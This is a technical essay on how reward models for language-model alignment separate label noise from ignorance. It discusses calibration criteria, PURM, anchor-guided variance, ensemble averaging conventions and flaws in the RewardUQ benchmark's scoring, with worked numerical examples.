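Suppose we have an ensemble of two members and two groups of comparisons. In the first group, both margins are 2, so both probabilities are 0.88, and 88% of the labels are 1. To match these labels, c₁ must be 1, because c₂ has no effect where the members agree. In the second group, the margins are 0 and 4 and the average probability is 0.74, but only 56% of the labels are 1. Setting c₂ to 2 changes the margins to −2 and 6. The probabilities become 0.12 and 0.998, and their average is 0.56, which matches the labels.

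The variance of the members' probabilities in the second group is now 0.19. The actual variance of p* in that group would be zero if p* were 0.56 for every comparison, and 0.25 if p* were 1 for 56% of them and 0 for the rest. The fitted constants are the same in both cases, because the method uses the spread only to correct the average.

Heiss and colleagues used this correction to reduce log loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods across several text classification tasks. With it, an ensemble of five could outperform conventionally recalibrated ensembles of up to 50. These results show that disagreement among the members helped to predict where their average was overconfident, but they don't establish whether the adjusted variance equals the variance of p*.

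### What a better observer might find

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument with an X-ray example. A model predicts from a scan whether a broken bone will need a cast, and for some scans it outputs 50%. These scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which is which. If no scan appears twice and each has one label, the evaluator sees an even split of labels in both cases.

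Ahdritz and colleagues note that the framework in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise. It compares outcomes that actually occurred with outcomes simulated from a model's predicted probabilities, and the model passes if no test in a chosen class can tell the two sets apart. Suppose the true probability is 1 for half of a population and 0 for the other half, and no efficient algorithm can detect who belongs to which half. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone then passes every efficient test, even though 0.5 is wrong for every individual.

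Whether two worlds look the same thus depends on what the observer can detect. In world B, someone might discover that annotators prefer the old chatbot exactly when the prompt asks for code. The label frequency would be 0 for coding prompts and 1 for all others, which would show that the reward model had been averaging over very different comparisons and that Ensemble 1's spread of zero was too narrow.

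No such discovery can show that a spread is too wide. In world A, an evaluator could test thousands of features and find a frequency of 0.7 in every group, but this would not refute ensemble 2, because some untested feature might still separate the comparisons. An evaluator can therefore use single labels to show that a model is ignorant of something, but not that it has nothing left to learn. Perez-Lebel and colleagues' estimate of grouping loss is a lower bound for the same reason.

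According to Ahdritz and colleagues, this limitation is inherent when an outcome can occur only once, as with a patient's health. Preferences are easier to check because a second annotator can judge the same comparison.

### Checking the mean for each reported distribution

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test of the spread that uses only single labels. The test groups inputs by the full set of the members' predictions, so two inputs with the same mean but different spreads fall into different groups. Hoarau says a model has epistemic calibration if the label frequency in each group equals the group's mean prediction.

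Hoarau's criterion is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose an ensemble has a mean of 0.7 on two equally large groups of comparisons. Its members agree closely on one group, where 80% of the labels are 1, and disagree on the other, where 60% are. The overall frequency is 0.7, so the ECE is zero, but the ensemble fails the criterion in both groups. The criterion detects errors in the mean that are related to the spread, the kind that JUCAL corrects.

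Hoarau also gives a form of the criterion that appears to test the spread directly. Let c be the label frequency in a group and φ the prediction of a randomly chosen member. The model is epistemically calibrated if and only if the average of (c − φ)² equals the variance of φ. On this reading, the reported variance must match the members' actual squared error.

The usual identity for bias and variance shows what this condition requires:

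average of (c − φ)² = (c − p̄)² + variance of φ.

Hoarau's proof relies on this identity. The squared error includes the variance of φ by construction, so setting the two equal cancels the variance and leaves (c − p̄)² = 0. This condition depends only on the mean, so a spread of any width satisfies it if the mean is right.

In the two-worlds example, the frequency c is 0.7. Seven members of ensemble 2 differ from it by 0.3 and three differ by 0.7. Their average squared error is therefore 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which equals the reported variance. For ensemble 1, both quantities are zero. An ensemble with five members at 0.6 and five at 0.8 would have 0.01 for both. All three ensembles pass in both worlds.

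Second-order calibration, which Johnson and colleagues introduced, differs from the criterion in this respect. It requires the reported variance to equal the variance of p* among the comparisons that the model groups together. Ensemble 2 fails that requirement in world A, where it reports a variance of 0.21 and the actual variance is zero.

Hoarau's Theorem 2 implies the same limit. If a model has epistemic calibration, its spread contains no information about the label beyond what the mean provides. Every group with a mean of 0.7, for example, has a label frequency of 0.7, whatever its spread. Hoarau takes this to mean that predictions can be trusted locally. But it also means that once a model satisfies the criterion, widening or narrowing the spread in any group while keeping the mean fixed would not affect how well the ensemble predicts single labels.

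In practice, the estimated score does depend on the spread, because the evaluator has to group similar but not identical predictions into one bin. If a member's prediction lies above the ensemble mean on some inputs in the bin and below it on others, these deviations partly cancel in the member's average but not in the reported variance, which creates a mismatch. This may explain one of Hoarau's results on the MNIST handwritten digits, where a likelihood-based method had an ECE of about 0.01 but an epistemic calibration error of 0.14. The method has no ensemble members, so Hoarau drew predictions at random around its output and included it only as an illustration. Hoarau proves that the estimate converges to the exact criterion as the bins shrink, and in that limit the variance cancels.

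### What assumptions about the reward add

The two-worlds argument depends on the assumption that the label on one comparison gives no information about p* for another beyond the overall rate of 70%. Reward models would be useless if that were true in general. They work because similar comparisons tend to have similar answers, and an evaluator can use this fact too.

Suppose p* hardly changes between very similar comparisons. Two labels on a pair of similar comparisons are then almost as informative as two labels on the same one. In world A, the two labels match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. In world B, they nearly always match. Under this assumption, one label per comparison is enough to tell the worlds apart.

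Bayesian methods obtain a spread from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible reward functions. They give more weight to functions that assign the observed labels a high probability. The functions that still have substantial weight agree closely near the training data but may differ elsewhere. The reported ignorance is the variance of their predictions for a new comparison. Bengs and colleagues accept this approach, arguing that learning about one's own ignorance is "necessarily Bayesian". They add that the prior then influences the reported uncertainty.

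A model's assumptions can entirely determine the spread it gives for p*. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 labels favour the new chatbot, and we fit two Bayesian models to them. The first assumes that every comparison has the same unknown p*. Its estimate of p* is 0.7, with a standard deviation of √(0.21 / 10,000), or about 0.005. The second assumes that annotators never disagree, so every p* is 1 or 0 and only the share of ones is unknown. For a new comparison, it gives p* a probability of 0.7 of being 1 and 0.3 of being 0. The standard deviation is then √0.21, or about 0.46, and would be about the same after a million labels.

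If the two models start with the same prior for the unknown rate, they assign the same probability to every possible set of labels. Bayesian model comparison, which weighs models by how well they predicted the data, therefore cannot favour either. The labels determined the mean of 0.7 but not the spread, which came from the assumptions.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) gives a lower bound on the average length of a 90% confidence interval for p* that is valid for every possible distribution of the data, with no assumptions about how p* varies. If p* is 0.7 everywhere and no input ever repeats, the average length is at least 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, for any sample size.

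Worlds A and B produce data that look the same, so an interval that is valid in world A must also be valid in world B. To be right in world B, it has to contain 1 for 70% of the comparisons and 0 for the other 30%. Even an interval that always contains 1 must also contain 0 at least two thirds of the time to be right in 90% of cases (0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9), so it usually has to cover the whole scale.

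The result changes when inputs repeat. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) studies n labelled inputs, each drawn with equal probability from M possibilities. The interval can shrink towards zero if M is much smaller than n², but not if M is much larger. A random sample starts to contain the same input twice when M is roughly n². Prompts and responses are free text and rarely repeat by chance, so preference data normally fall in the case where the interval cannot shrink towards zero, unless someone collects repeated labels on purpose.

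Assumptions about p* can shorten the intervals, but the weaker ones require a lot of data. If p* follows a simple formula, such as a logistic function of a few features, standard statistical methods give accurate intervals. Barber notes that if we assume only that p* changes gradually, the error of a nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the error takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as many labels, though the relevant d can be smaller if the data occupy only part of the feature space. Barber also warns that either kind of interval is invalid if its assumption is false.

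Johnson and colleagues demonstrated this failure by training several methods on a large sample from a function p* that varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. An ensemble and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model that assumes a certain degree of smoothness) both missed the rapid variation but gave low uncertainty estimates there. Their assumptions ruled out the correct function, so more data had only lowered their uncertainty about a wrong one.

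Hoarau found a similar dependence even for the calibration of the mean. Bayesian logistic regression, which assumes a straight boundary between two classes, was almost perfectly calibrated on synthetic data with such a boundary. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was among the worst of the methods that Hoarau considered compatible with the criterion.

Ahdritz and colleagues point out that Bayesian uncertainty has a guaranteed meaning only if the true function is among those the model considers and the computation is accurate enough. With unlimited data, the posterior then concentrates on the truth. They add that it is often difficult or impossible to test whether the model considers the true function. Held-out labels can refute a model that predicts the wrong frequency for some recognisable group, but the two Bayesian models above predict the same frequencies and differ only in their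 spread.

For reward models, the assumption that similar comparisons have similar p* is reasonable for some prompts and poor for others. Changing a few words of a poem seldom reverses people's preference, but a one-character change can stop a program from running. Two comparisons with almost identical text can therefore have p* values near 1 and 0.

Ensembles also depend on assumptions, though developers rarely state them. Heiss and colleagues point out that the spread depends on the batch size, learning rate, initialisation and regularisation, which developers usually choose without considering how much the members will disagree. Standard advice conflicts on whether to train each member on a resampled dataset or on all the data. Any false assumption that all the members share adds an error that does not show up in their disagreement.

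## How do reward models mix up label noise and ignorance?

Designers of reward models also assume that a particular output represents the model's ignorance. In several common designs, that output instead reflects label noise, a mixture of noise and ignorance, or an arbitrary constant unrelated to either.

### Small margins

The measure of uncertainty that takes the least compute needs only one reward model. When two responses have nearly equal rewards, the preference probability is close to 0.5 and its entropy is close to 1 bit, so some researchers treat the comparison as uncertain. *RewardUQ* points out that such methods describe uncertainty about the preference without modelling uncertainty about the reward.

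A probability of 0.5 can come from divided annotators or from missing data, as with the poems and the programming question. A network can also output a large margin despite missing data. A network trained on no examples of a particular programming language still outputs some margin for two answers written in it. If that margin is 3, the probability is 0.95 and the entropy is only 0.28 bits.

Confusing label noise with ignorance matters when a developer uses uncertainty to decide which comparisons to send to annotators. Gleave and Irving used a reward model for summaries to choose 4,096 comparisons, each time taking the one with a probability nearest 0.5 from 16 random candidates. This was not significantly better than choosing at random. They suspect that the method favoured comparisons on which people disagree, where a single label provides little information. Label noise varied widely in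 their data and was often large enough to mask ignorance. The experiment doesn't confirm this explanation, though, because choosing comparisons by the variance of an ensemble's probabilities should avoid the problem but did no better.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats low confidence as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement between a model's output heads as epistemic uncertainty. Duan and colleagues train process reward models, which judge whether each step of a mathematical solution is correct, and put several output heads on one language model. They send a solution to an expensive AI judge for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average prediction has a confidence below 0.95 or the standard deviation of their probabilities exceeds 0.005. But a step in a calculation is usually either right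 or wrong, so apart from the judge's own mistakes, most of the doubt behind low confidence is ignorance that a better model could remove.

They found that the two criteria worked better together than either did alone. This may be because heads that share a language model can all give 0.6 to a step that none of them can evaluate. In that case the heads agree, so only the confidence criterion selects the solution.

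### Noise in the label or noise in the reward

A model with one reward per response can represent divided opinion only by making the margin smaller. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* found that Bradley–Terry models had smaller margins when trained on the fraction of annotators who chose each response than when trained on the majority's choice. Some researchers therefore give the model a second output, the variance of the reward.

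The newer models differ from the Bradley–Terry model mainly in that they estimate the size of the noise for each response, while the Bradley–Terry model fixes it. Both can be written with the noise in the reward instead of the label. For the Bradley–Terry model, suppose each response's perceived quality is its reward r plus a random term from a standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. The chance of picking A is then exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)).

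Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train such a model (PURM) on ordinary comparisons. It gives each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s. The difference between two random rewards follows a normal distribution, so the preference probability is

p = average of σ(z), where z has mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance s(A)² + s(B)².

For a given mean margin, more variance moves p towards 0.5. If 70% of the labels on some type of comparison favour A, a mean margin of 0.85 with no variance fits them, and so does a mean margin of 2 with a standard deviation of 3.4. The first describes a small difference in quality, and the second a large average difference with widely varying opinions. The labels on these comparisons are not enough to determine which is right.

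Sun and colleagues explain how the variance can still be learned. Extra variance makes the observed label less probable when the model's mean rewards favour the response the annotator chose, and more probable when they favour the other response. Training therefore reduces the variance in the first case and increases it in the second, so the variance grows where labels often contradict the means. But labels can contradict the means because annotators disagree with each other or because the model is wrong, and the variance grows in both cases.

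The code in their appendix also implements the loss incorrectly. It averages log σ(z) over 1,000 random draws, whereas the formula takes the logarithm of the average σ(z). Because −log σ(z) is a convex function of z, spreading out the draws always increases its average. This version of the loss therefore pushes every variance towards zero, even where the model favours the wrong response.

Lou and colleagues train their means and variances on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness instead of comparisons. Ratings, unlike comparisons, show how far a prediction missed, but a model trained on them can still mix up label noise and ignorance. Suppose all raters give the same half of the responses a 2 and the other half a 4, and the model cannot tell the two halves apart. The best fit is a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. This variance would count as aleatoric, although the raters never disagree.

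That example assumes maximum-likelihood training, one of two methods that Lou and colleagues tried. The other draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the actual rating R. Averaged over the draws, this loss is (μ − R)² + s², which is lowest at s = 0 however much the ratings vary. This second method scored higher on RewardBench (92.9 against 91.7 from the same starting model), so accuracy did not indicate whether the predicted variance was meaningful.

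### PURM's two tests

Sun and colleagues tested PURM on simulated versions of both kinds of uncertainty. For label noise, they reversed a share of the training labels, from none to all of them. The reported uncertainty on RewardBench rose as the share approached one half and then fell, because the model learned the reversed preferences with increasing confidence. For ignorance, they applied the model to five specialised datasets covering mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. The uncertainty was between 0.046 and 0.065, compared with 0.031 on familiar chat data.

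Both tests use the same score. It measures how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the average. If two distributions have the same standard deviation s, their overlap is

exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (8s²)).

Sun and colleagues chose this score because a variance is large or small only relative to the differences between means. But the score can also change when only the means change. With s = 1, the overlap is 0.61 for two rewards that are 2 apart and 0.98 for two that are 0.4 apart.

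Reversing labels pulls the rewards together, so the score would rise as the reversal rate approached 50% even if the model never changed its variances. The score would also be higher on a specialised dataset if the responses in it received similar rewards. The tests show that the score reacts to noisy labels and to unfamiliar text, but not that it can be used to tell them apart. A developer who sees a score of 0.05 for a new response can't tell which caused it.

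### What anchor labels identify

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that comparisons alone cannot determine a model's reward means and variances. It studies a version in which the normal distribution supplies all of the noise:

p = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the mean reward. Adding a constant to every mean leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give p = 0.76, as do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. When a prompt has only two responses, the problem is worse, because one probability has to determine a margin and two variances.

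The anchors that resolve this are two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of a yes, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of judgments put a response above the low threshold while 16% put it above the high one. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so r = 0 and s = 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, r is still 0 but s is 2. Two anchors are therefore enough to determine both r and s, provided perceived quality follows a normal distribution.

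The anchors identify the variance in perceived quality, which is label noise, not how little the model has learned about a response. In the experiments, the anchors came from an external reward model or from language models acting as judges. A fixed reward model always gives the same response the same score, so its true q₁ and q₂ are each 0 or 1. If the trained model outputs 0.84, it has failed to predict that score exactly. The learned variance may therefore include the trained model's ignorance of the judge's scores as well as the human disagreement in the preference labels.

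The anchors improved accuracy in most of the tests. When a three-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per comparison, used anchors from an external reward model, its accuracy rose from 73.2% to 82.1% on RewardBench but fell from 57.7% to 56.3% on a second benchmark, PPE-P. Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from what the external model had already learned about good responses, so the gain is weak evidence that the variance is right.

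### Ensembles that copy human disagreement

Developers usually want the reward models in an ensemble to disagree where the training data are uninformative. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead want them to disagree where people disagree. They call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the share of its models that give A the higher reward equals the share of annotators who prefer A.

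Despite its name, this condition is stricter than first-order calibration because the vote share has to equal p* for each comparison separately. The error is the average squared distance between the vote share and p*, so it includes the grouping loss.

Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one member at a time, training each new member on the gap between the annotators' vote shares and the existing ensemble's. On unseen prompts from four datasets with several labels per comparison, ensembles of two to four members often had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve by voting. That limit applies only to models that must choose one response instead of outputting a probability. If 63% of annotators prefer A, a vote for A has a squared error of 0.37², or 0.137, while a single Bradley–Terry model that outputs 0.63 has no error.

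A pairwise calibrated ensemble correctly represents label variation, but its spread does not measure ignorance. For the poems, where p* is 0.5, half of the members would vote for each response. If we treat the votes as probabilities of 1 and 0, the usual decomposition gives an epistemic variance of 0.25 and no label noise, when the true values are the reverse. More training data would not reduce this spread, because the ensemble is trained to produce it. A developer who penalised it would steer the chatbot away from poems that half of readers prefer.

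To measure ignorance with this design, a developer could train several whole ensembles and compare their vote shares. If the shares were close together, such as 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, the data would probably be enough to determine the split in preferences. If they were far apart, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the data probably would not be enough. Individual members are harder to interpret because, as Halpern and colleagues note, infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce the same vote shares, so a member need not correspond to any real group of people.

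### Rewards with different zero points

Ensemble members can agree on a preference while their rewards differ by a constant. For example, if one member gives responses A and B rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 11 and 10, both members predict that A is preferred with probability 0.73, but the standard deviation of each response's reward across the two members is 7.1.

This constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that this makes an ensemble's minimum and median reward meaningless. Some developers use the minimum as a cautious estimate. If one member gives responses A and B rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 11 and 14, the minima are 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. Subtracting 20 from the second member's rewards changes none of its preferences, but the minima become −9 and −6, so B wins.

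The offsets can also distort the range of plausible preference probabilities. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses which responses to compare. To get the highest plausible preference probability for A, the system adds a multiple of the standard deviation to A's mean reward and subtracts a multiple from B's. It does the opposite to get the lowest. *RewardUQ* uses the same bounds. For the members above, with a multiple of one, the range runs from almost 0 to almost 1, although both members give 0.73. One of the selection rules that Melikidze and colleagues test picks the pair with the widest range, so without a correction it could select pairs for labeling only because arbitrary offsets widen their range.

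*Helping or Herding?* proposes the centring penalty that *RewardUQ* adopted. For each training comparison, it adds

η × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

to the loss, where η is a small positive number. The pairs (1, 0) and (11, 10) both become (0.5, −0.5), with the same margin as before, and the false disagreement disappears. When every member's two rewards sum to zero, each reward is plus or minus half the margin. The range described above then depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the margins, as it should.

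The penalty applies to training prompts, so the members' constants may still differ on unfamiliar ones. Calculating the spread from margins or probabilities avoids this problem because the constants cancel within each comparison. They don't cancel in PURM's overlap score because it compares rewards across different prompts.

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and applied them to the four parts of RewardBench. The rewards were on a scale from 1 to 20.

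| Part of RewardBench | Median variance of the preferred response's reward | Median variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

The margins varied much less than the individual rewards. Independent errors in the two rewards would have made the margins vary more, so most of the variation was common to both responses. The choice of measure also changes which comparisons look uncertain. Chat has the lowest reward variance of the four but the highest margin variance.

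### Averaging before or after the logistic function

An ensemble's preference probability depends on whether we average its members' margins before or after converting them to probabilities. Suppose two members give margins of +6 and −2. The average margin is 2, which the logistic function converts to 0.88. Converting each margin first gives 0.998 and 0.12, which average to 0.56. *RewardUQ* averages the rewards first, which gives 0.88. The decomposition of an ensemble's variance uses the average probability, 0.56.

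Mixing the two conventions can produce a negative value for label noise, which is impossible. The variance of the two members' probabilities, which measures ignorance, is 0.193. A prediction of 0.56 has a total variance of 0.247, which leaves 0.054 for label noise. But a prediction of 0.88 has a total variance of only 0.105, which would make the label noise −0.088.

Averaging an ensemble's margins gives extreme members more influence than averaging their probabilities does. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, a 2022 study of classifiers, notes that adding the models' margins is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities. If three members give A margins of +6, −2 and −2 over B, the average margin gives A a probability of 0.66. The average of their probabilities is 0.41, which favours B.

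*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined models given only the sound or only the images of short video clips. Averaging the models' outputs before converting them to probabilities was more accurate than averaging them afterwards at every ensemble size from two to eight. Higher accuracy doesn't settle which method to use, because a method can pick the right answer more often and still give it the wrong probability.

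Calibrating each ensemble member first doesn't solve this, because well-calibrated members can form a badly calibrated ensemble (Wu and Gales, 2021, *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*). Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the preferred response, and two members rely on different clues, each right 70% of the time, independently of the other. Each member gives 0.7 to the response its clue favours, so each is calibrated. But when both clues favour A, A is preferred 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84% of the time. Both ways of averaging give 0.7, which is too low even though the members' spread is zero.

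Averaging the probabilities lets ignorance affect the prediction, because the average moves towards 0.5 as the margins spread out around a fixed nonzero mean. PURM performs the same calculation with its random rewards. If the margins are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 3.4, a large ensemble and PURM both give a preference probability of 0.70. The 3.4 is supposed to represent what the training data left undetermined in the ensemble, but how much the rewards themselves vary in PURM.

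## What do current uncertainty benchmarks reward?

A benchmark could expose these confusions by penalizing any error in a model's estimate of its own ignorance. *RewardUQ*, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in February 2026, scores models' uncertainty estimates as well as their predictions. But a model can score well on it even if it overestimates or underestimates its ignorance.

### How RewardUQ compares methods

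Each of the four methods assigns each response a reward r and an uncertainty u. Two are the ensembles described earlier, in which u is the standard deviation of the members' rewards. One has 20 small heads and the other has eight LoRA adapters.

Monte Carlo dropout uses a single language model, fine-tuned directly on comparisons. The reward depends on how much more probability this model gives to a response than the original model did. The method computes the reward 20 times, each time switching off a random part of the last layer's input, and takes the standard deviation.

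The Bayesian linear head computes the reward as a weighted sum of the language model's features z, and estimates how precisely the training data determine the weights. Its uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and λ is a small constant. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves H unchanged, so u depends on which features differed within the training pairs, not on whether the labels agreed. Features that encode only the prompt cancel in z⁺ − z⁻, so the data never reduce the uncertainty about their weights. With λ = 0.01, a prompt feature of 0.1 adds 0.1² / 0.01 = 1 to the variance of both rewards, although it cannot affect the margin.

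For every method, the bounds on a reward are r ± βu. The researchers set the multiplier β by hand, to 2 for the head ensemble and dropout and to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. If the true reward were normally distributed around r with standard deviation u, bounds with β = 2 would contain it 95% of the time, and bounds with β = 0.5 would contain it 38% of the time.

A prediction is confident if the bounds on the two responses' rewards do not overlap. For example, if response A has a reward of 1.8, response B has a reward of 0.7, β = 2 and both uncertainties are 0.2, the bounds are 1.4 to 2.2 for A and 0.3 to 1.1 for B, so the prediction that people prefer A is confident. If both uncertainties are 0.3, the bounds are 1.2 to 2.4 and 0.1 to 1.3, which overlap. Equivalently, a prediction is confident exactly when both bounds on the preference probability lie on the same side of 0.5. Those bounds,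 derived as described earlier, are 0.57 and 0.87 in the first case and 0.48 and 0.91 in the second.

The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, using about 62,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound calibration error above 0.01, and chose the remaining setting with the highest ranking score. They then tested the models on RewardBench. To see whether the results held for other data, they also trained on the preference datasets from Skywork (about 77,000 comparisons) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000).

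The starting models were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA ensemble and dropout need more compute, so the researchers tested them only up to 4 billion parameters.

The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but trailed the head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model made a large difference, especially for these two methods, because they keep the language model frozen and depend on its features. They did much better with Skywork models and fell behind the LoRA ensemble and dropout when they started from plain Qwen 3.

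Larger models brought diminishing gains in the ranking score, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. On RewardBench, the bound calibration error typically stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the head ensemble using the plain 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. That ensemble also had a poor ranking score, and the researchers suggest that large models can overfit in this setting.

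### The bound calibration error

To compute the bound calibration error, an evaluator sorts the lower bounds on the preference probability into bins and compares them with the labels:

bound error = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × max(lₘ − fₘ, 0).

Here lₘ is the average lower bound in bin m and fₘ is the observed label frequency. A bin adds to the error only if lₘ is above fₘ. The matching formula for the upper bounds gives the same result on a symmetrised test set.

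The formula does not penalize wide bounds. A model that gives bounds of 0 and 1 for every comparison has zero error, because no label frequency can fall outside them, even though these bounds contain no information about what people prefer.

Zero-width bounds also pass if the mean is calibrated, because both bounds then equal the predicted probability, which equals the label frequency. Ensemble 1 in the two-worlds example therefore has zero bound error in both worlds, although its spread is too narrow in world B.

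If the mean is miscalibrated, bounds with no width have an error equal to half the ECE, because each prediction that is too high on a symmetrised set has a reversed copy that is too low, and the formula counts only the one that is too high. The overconfident model in the earlier table of ten comparisons had an ECE of 0.10, so its bound error with no spread would be 0.05. An ensemble with no spread can meet the threshold of 0.01 if its ECE is at most 0.02. With 1,000 validation comparisons and ten equally full bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model with no spread a bound error of about 0.01, so some spread makes it easier to pass.

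The error can be zero even when the bounds miss every p*. Suppose a model gives bounds of 0.6 and 0.8 to a group of comparisons, half with p* = 0.95 and half with p* = 0.45. The label frequency is 0.7, which is inside the bounds, so the error is zero. The formula compares the bounds with group averages, as the ECE does, so it does not detect the grouping loss.

A large bound error, such as the head ensemble's at 32 billion parameters, is still informative because it means the bounds were too narrow to include even the average label frequency. A small error is harder to interpret without knowing how wide the bounds are. For methods that predict a set of possible label distributions, *probly* reports both the size of the sets and how often they contain the true distribution.

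### The ranking score

The ranking score does penalise excessive width, since a model that is never confident scores zero. Let T and F be the fractions of predictions that are right and wrong, and let CT and CF be the fractions that are confident and right, and confident and wrong. The score is

RS = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT),

where α is between 0 and 1. The researchers use α = 0.2.

Suppose half of the comparisons have p* = 0.98 and half have p* = 0.55, and a model predicts each value exactly. It always picks the response that most people prefer, so its choice matches the label on 98% of the first half and 55% of the second. T is then 0.765 and F is 0.235, which makes the denominators 0.812 and 0.388.

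The model has no ignorance, so the correct uncertainty is zero and every prediction is confident. Its score is 0.765 / 0.812 − 0.235 / 0.388, or about 0.34. If it instead falsely reports ignorance on the noisy half, only its predictions on the other half are confident, and the score rises to 0.49 / 0.812 − 0.01 / 0.388, or about 0.58.

| Uncertainty reported | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
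|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct) | 76.5% | 23.5% | 0.34 |
| Large on the noisy half, none elsewhere | 49% | 1% | 0.58 |
| The same for every response (u = 0.25) | 49% | 1% | 0.58 |
| Very large everywhere | 0% | 0% | 0 |

All four versions have zero ECE and zero bound error, so the selection rule would choose either version that scores 0.58 over the correct one. In the third row, u is constant, so it contains no information about individual responses and only acts as a cut-off on the margin. With β = 2, a prediction is confident if its margin exceeds 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1, so predictions with p* = 0.98 (margin 3.89) are confident and those with p* = 0.55 (margin 0.20) are not.

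We can work out when confidence raises the score in general. If a model is right on a fraction q of some group of comparisons, being confident on that group adds q / (T + αF) per comparison and subtracts (1 − q) / (F + αT). The gain exceeds the loss if

q > (T + αF) / (1 + α),

which is 0.677 in the example. Only the frequency of correct answers matters. A model that knows that people are split 60–40 and a model that is right 60% of the time because it lacks data both do better by reporting uncertainty.

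Changing α would not solve the problem. If α is above about 0.68, the correct report in the example gets the higher score. But at α = 1 the condition becomes q > 0.5, so a model that is better than chance on every kind of comparison scores highest by reporting no uncertainty, however little it knows.

Accuracy alone also raises the score. A model that reports no uncertainty scores 0.24 if it is right 70% of the time and 0.62 if it is right 90% of the time. This complicates the finding about starting models, since the Skywork versions were more accurate. The researchers note that these versions also had a better balance of confident correct predictions to confident errors, but better rewards could produce that balance even if the spread were no more informative. A single reward model with a cut-off on its margin would have been a useful baseline, but the four methods don't include one.

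### The case for the score

The ETH researchers describe many of the score's trade-offs themselves. For example, they show that at α = 0, a model that is confident in 40% of its correct predictions and 20% of its wrong ones ties with one that is confident in 70% and 50%, respectively. They chose α = 0.2 as a compromise between confidence and accuracy, and acknowledge that the score may not capture everything that matters when developers use the models.

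The test set, *RewardBench*, also has less label noise than the worked example. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) paired its responses so that one is better for a reason people can verify, such as a bug or a factual error in the other. They say a good reward model should pick the better one every time. On ordinary preference test sets, accuracy tops out at 60% to 70% because annotators disagree. If p* is close to 1 for nearly every pair in *RewardBench*, most errors come from the model's ignorance, and a confident error is a fault in the model.

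This defence is weaker for the validation set, UltraFeedback, because its labels had no such check. The researchers used it to choose each method's settings. The final test, RewardBench, has clean labels and therefore few comparisons like the poems, on which people are evenly divided, so it can't show whether a method wrongly treats such disagreement as ignorance.

Screening out likely errors is also a legitimate aim. A developer who wants to discard unreliable labels or send hard cases to a person may not care whether the problem is noise or ignorance. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that the right measure of uncertainty depends on the task. A model that may decline to answer minimizes its average loss on the remaining inputs by declining the ones with the highest expected loss, so the right measure there is total uncertainty,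 which includes label noise. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, they found that mutual information, a measure of ignorance, worked best.

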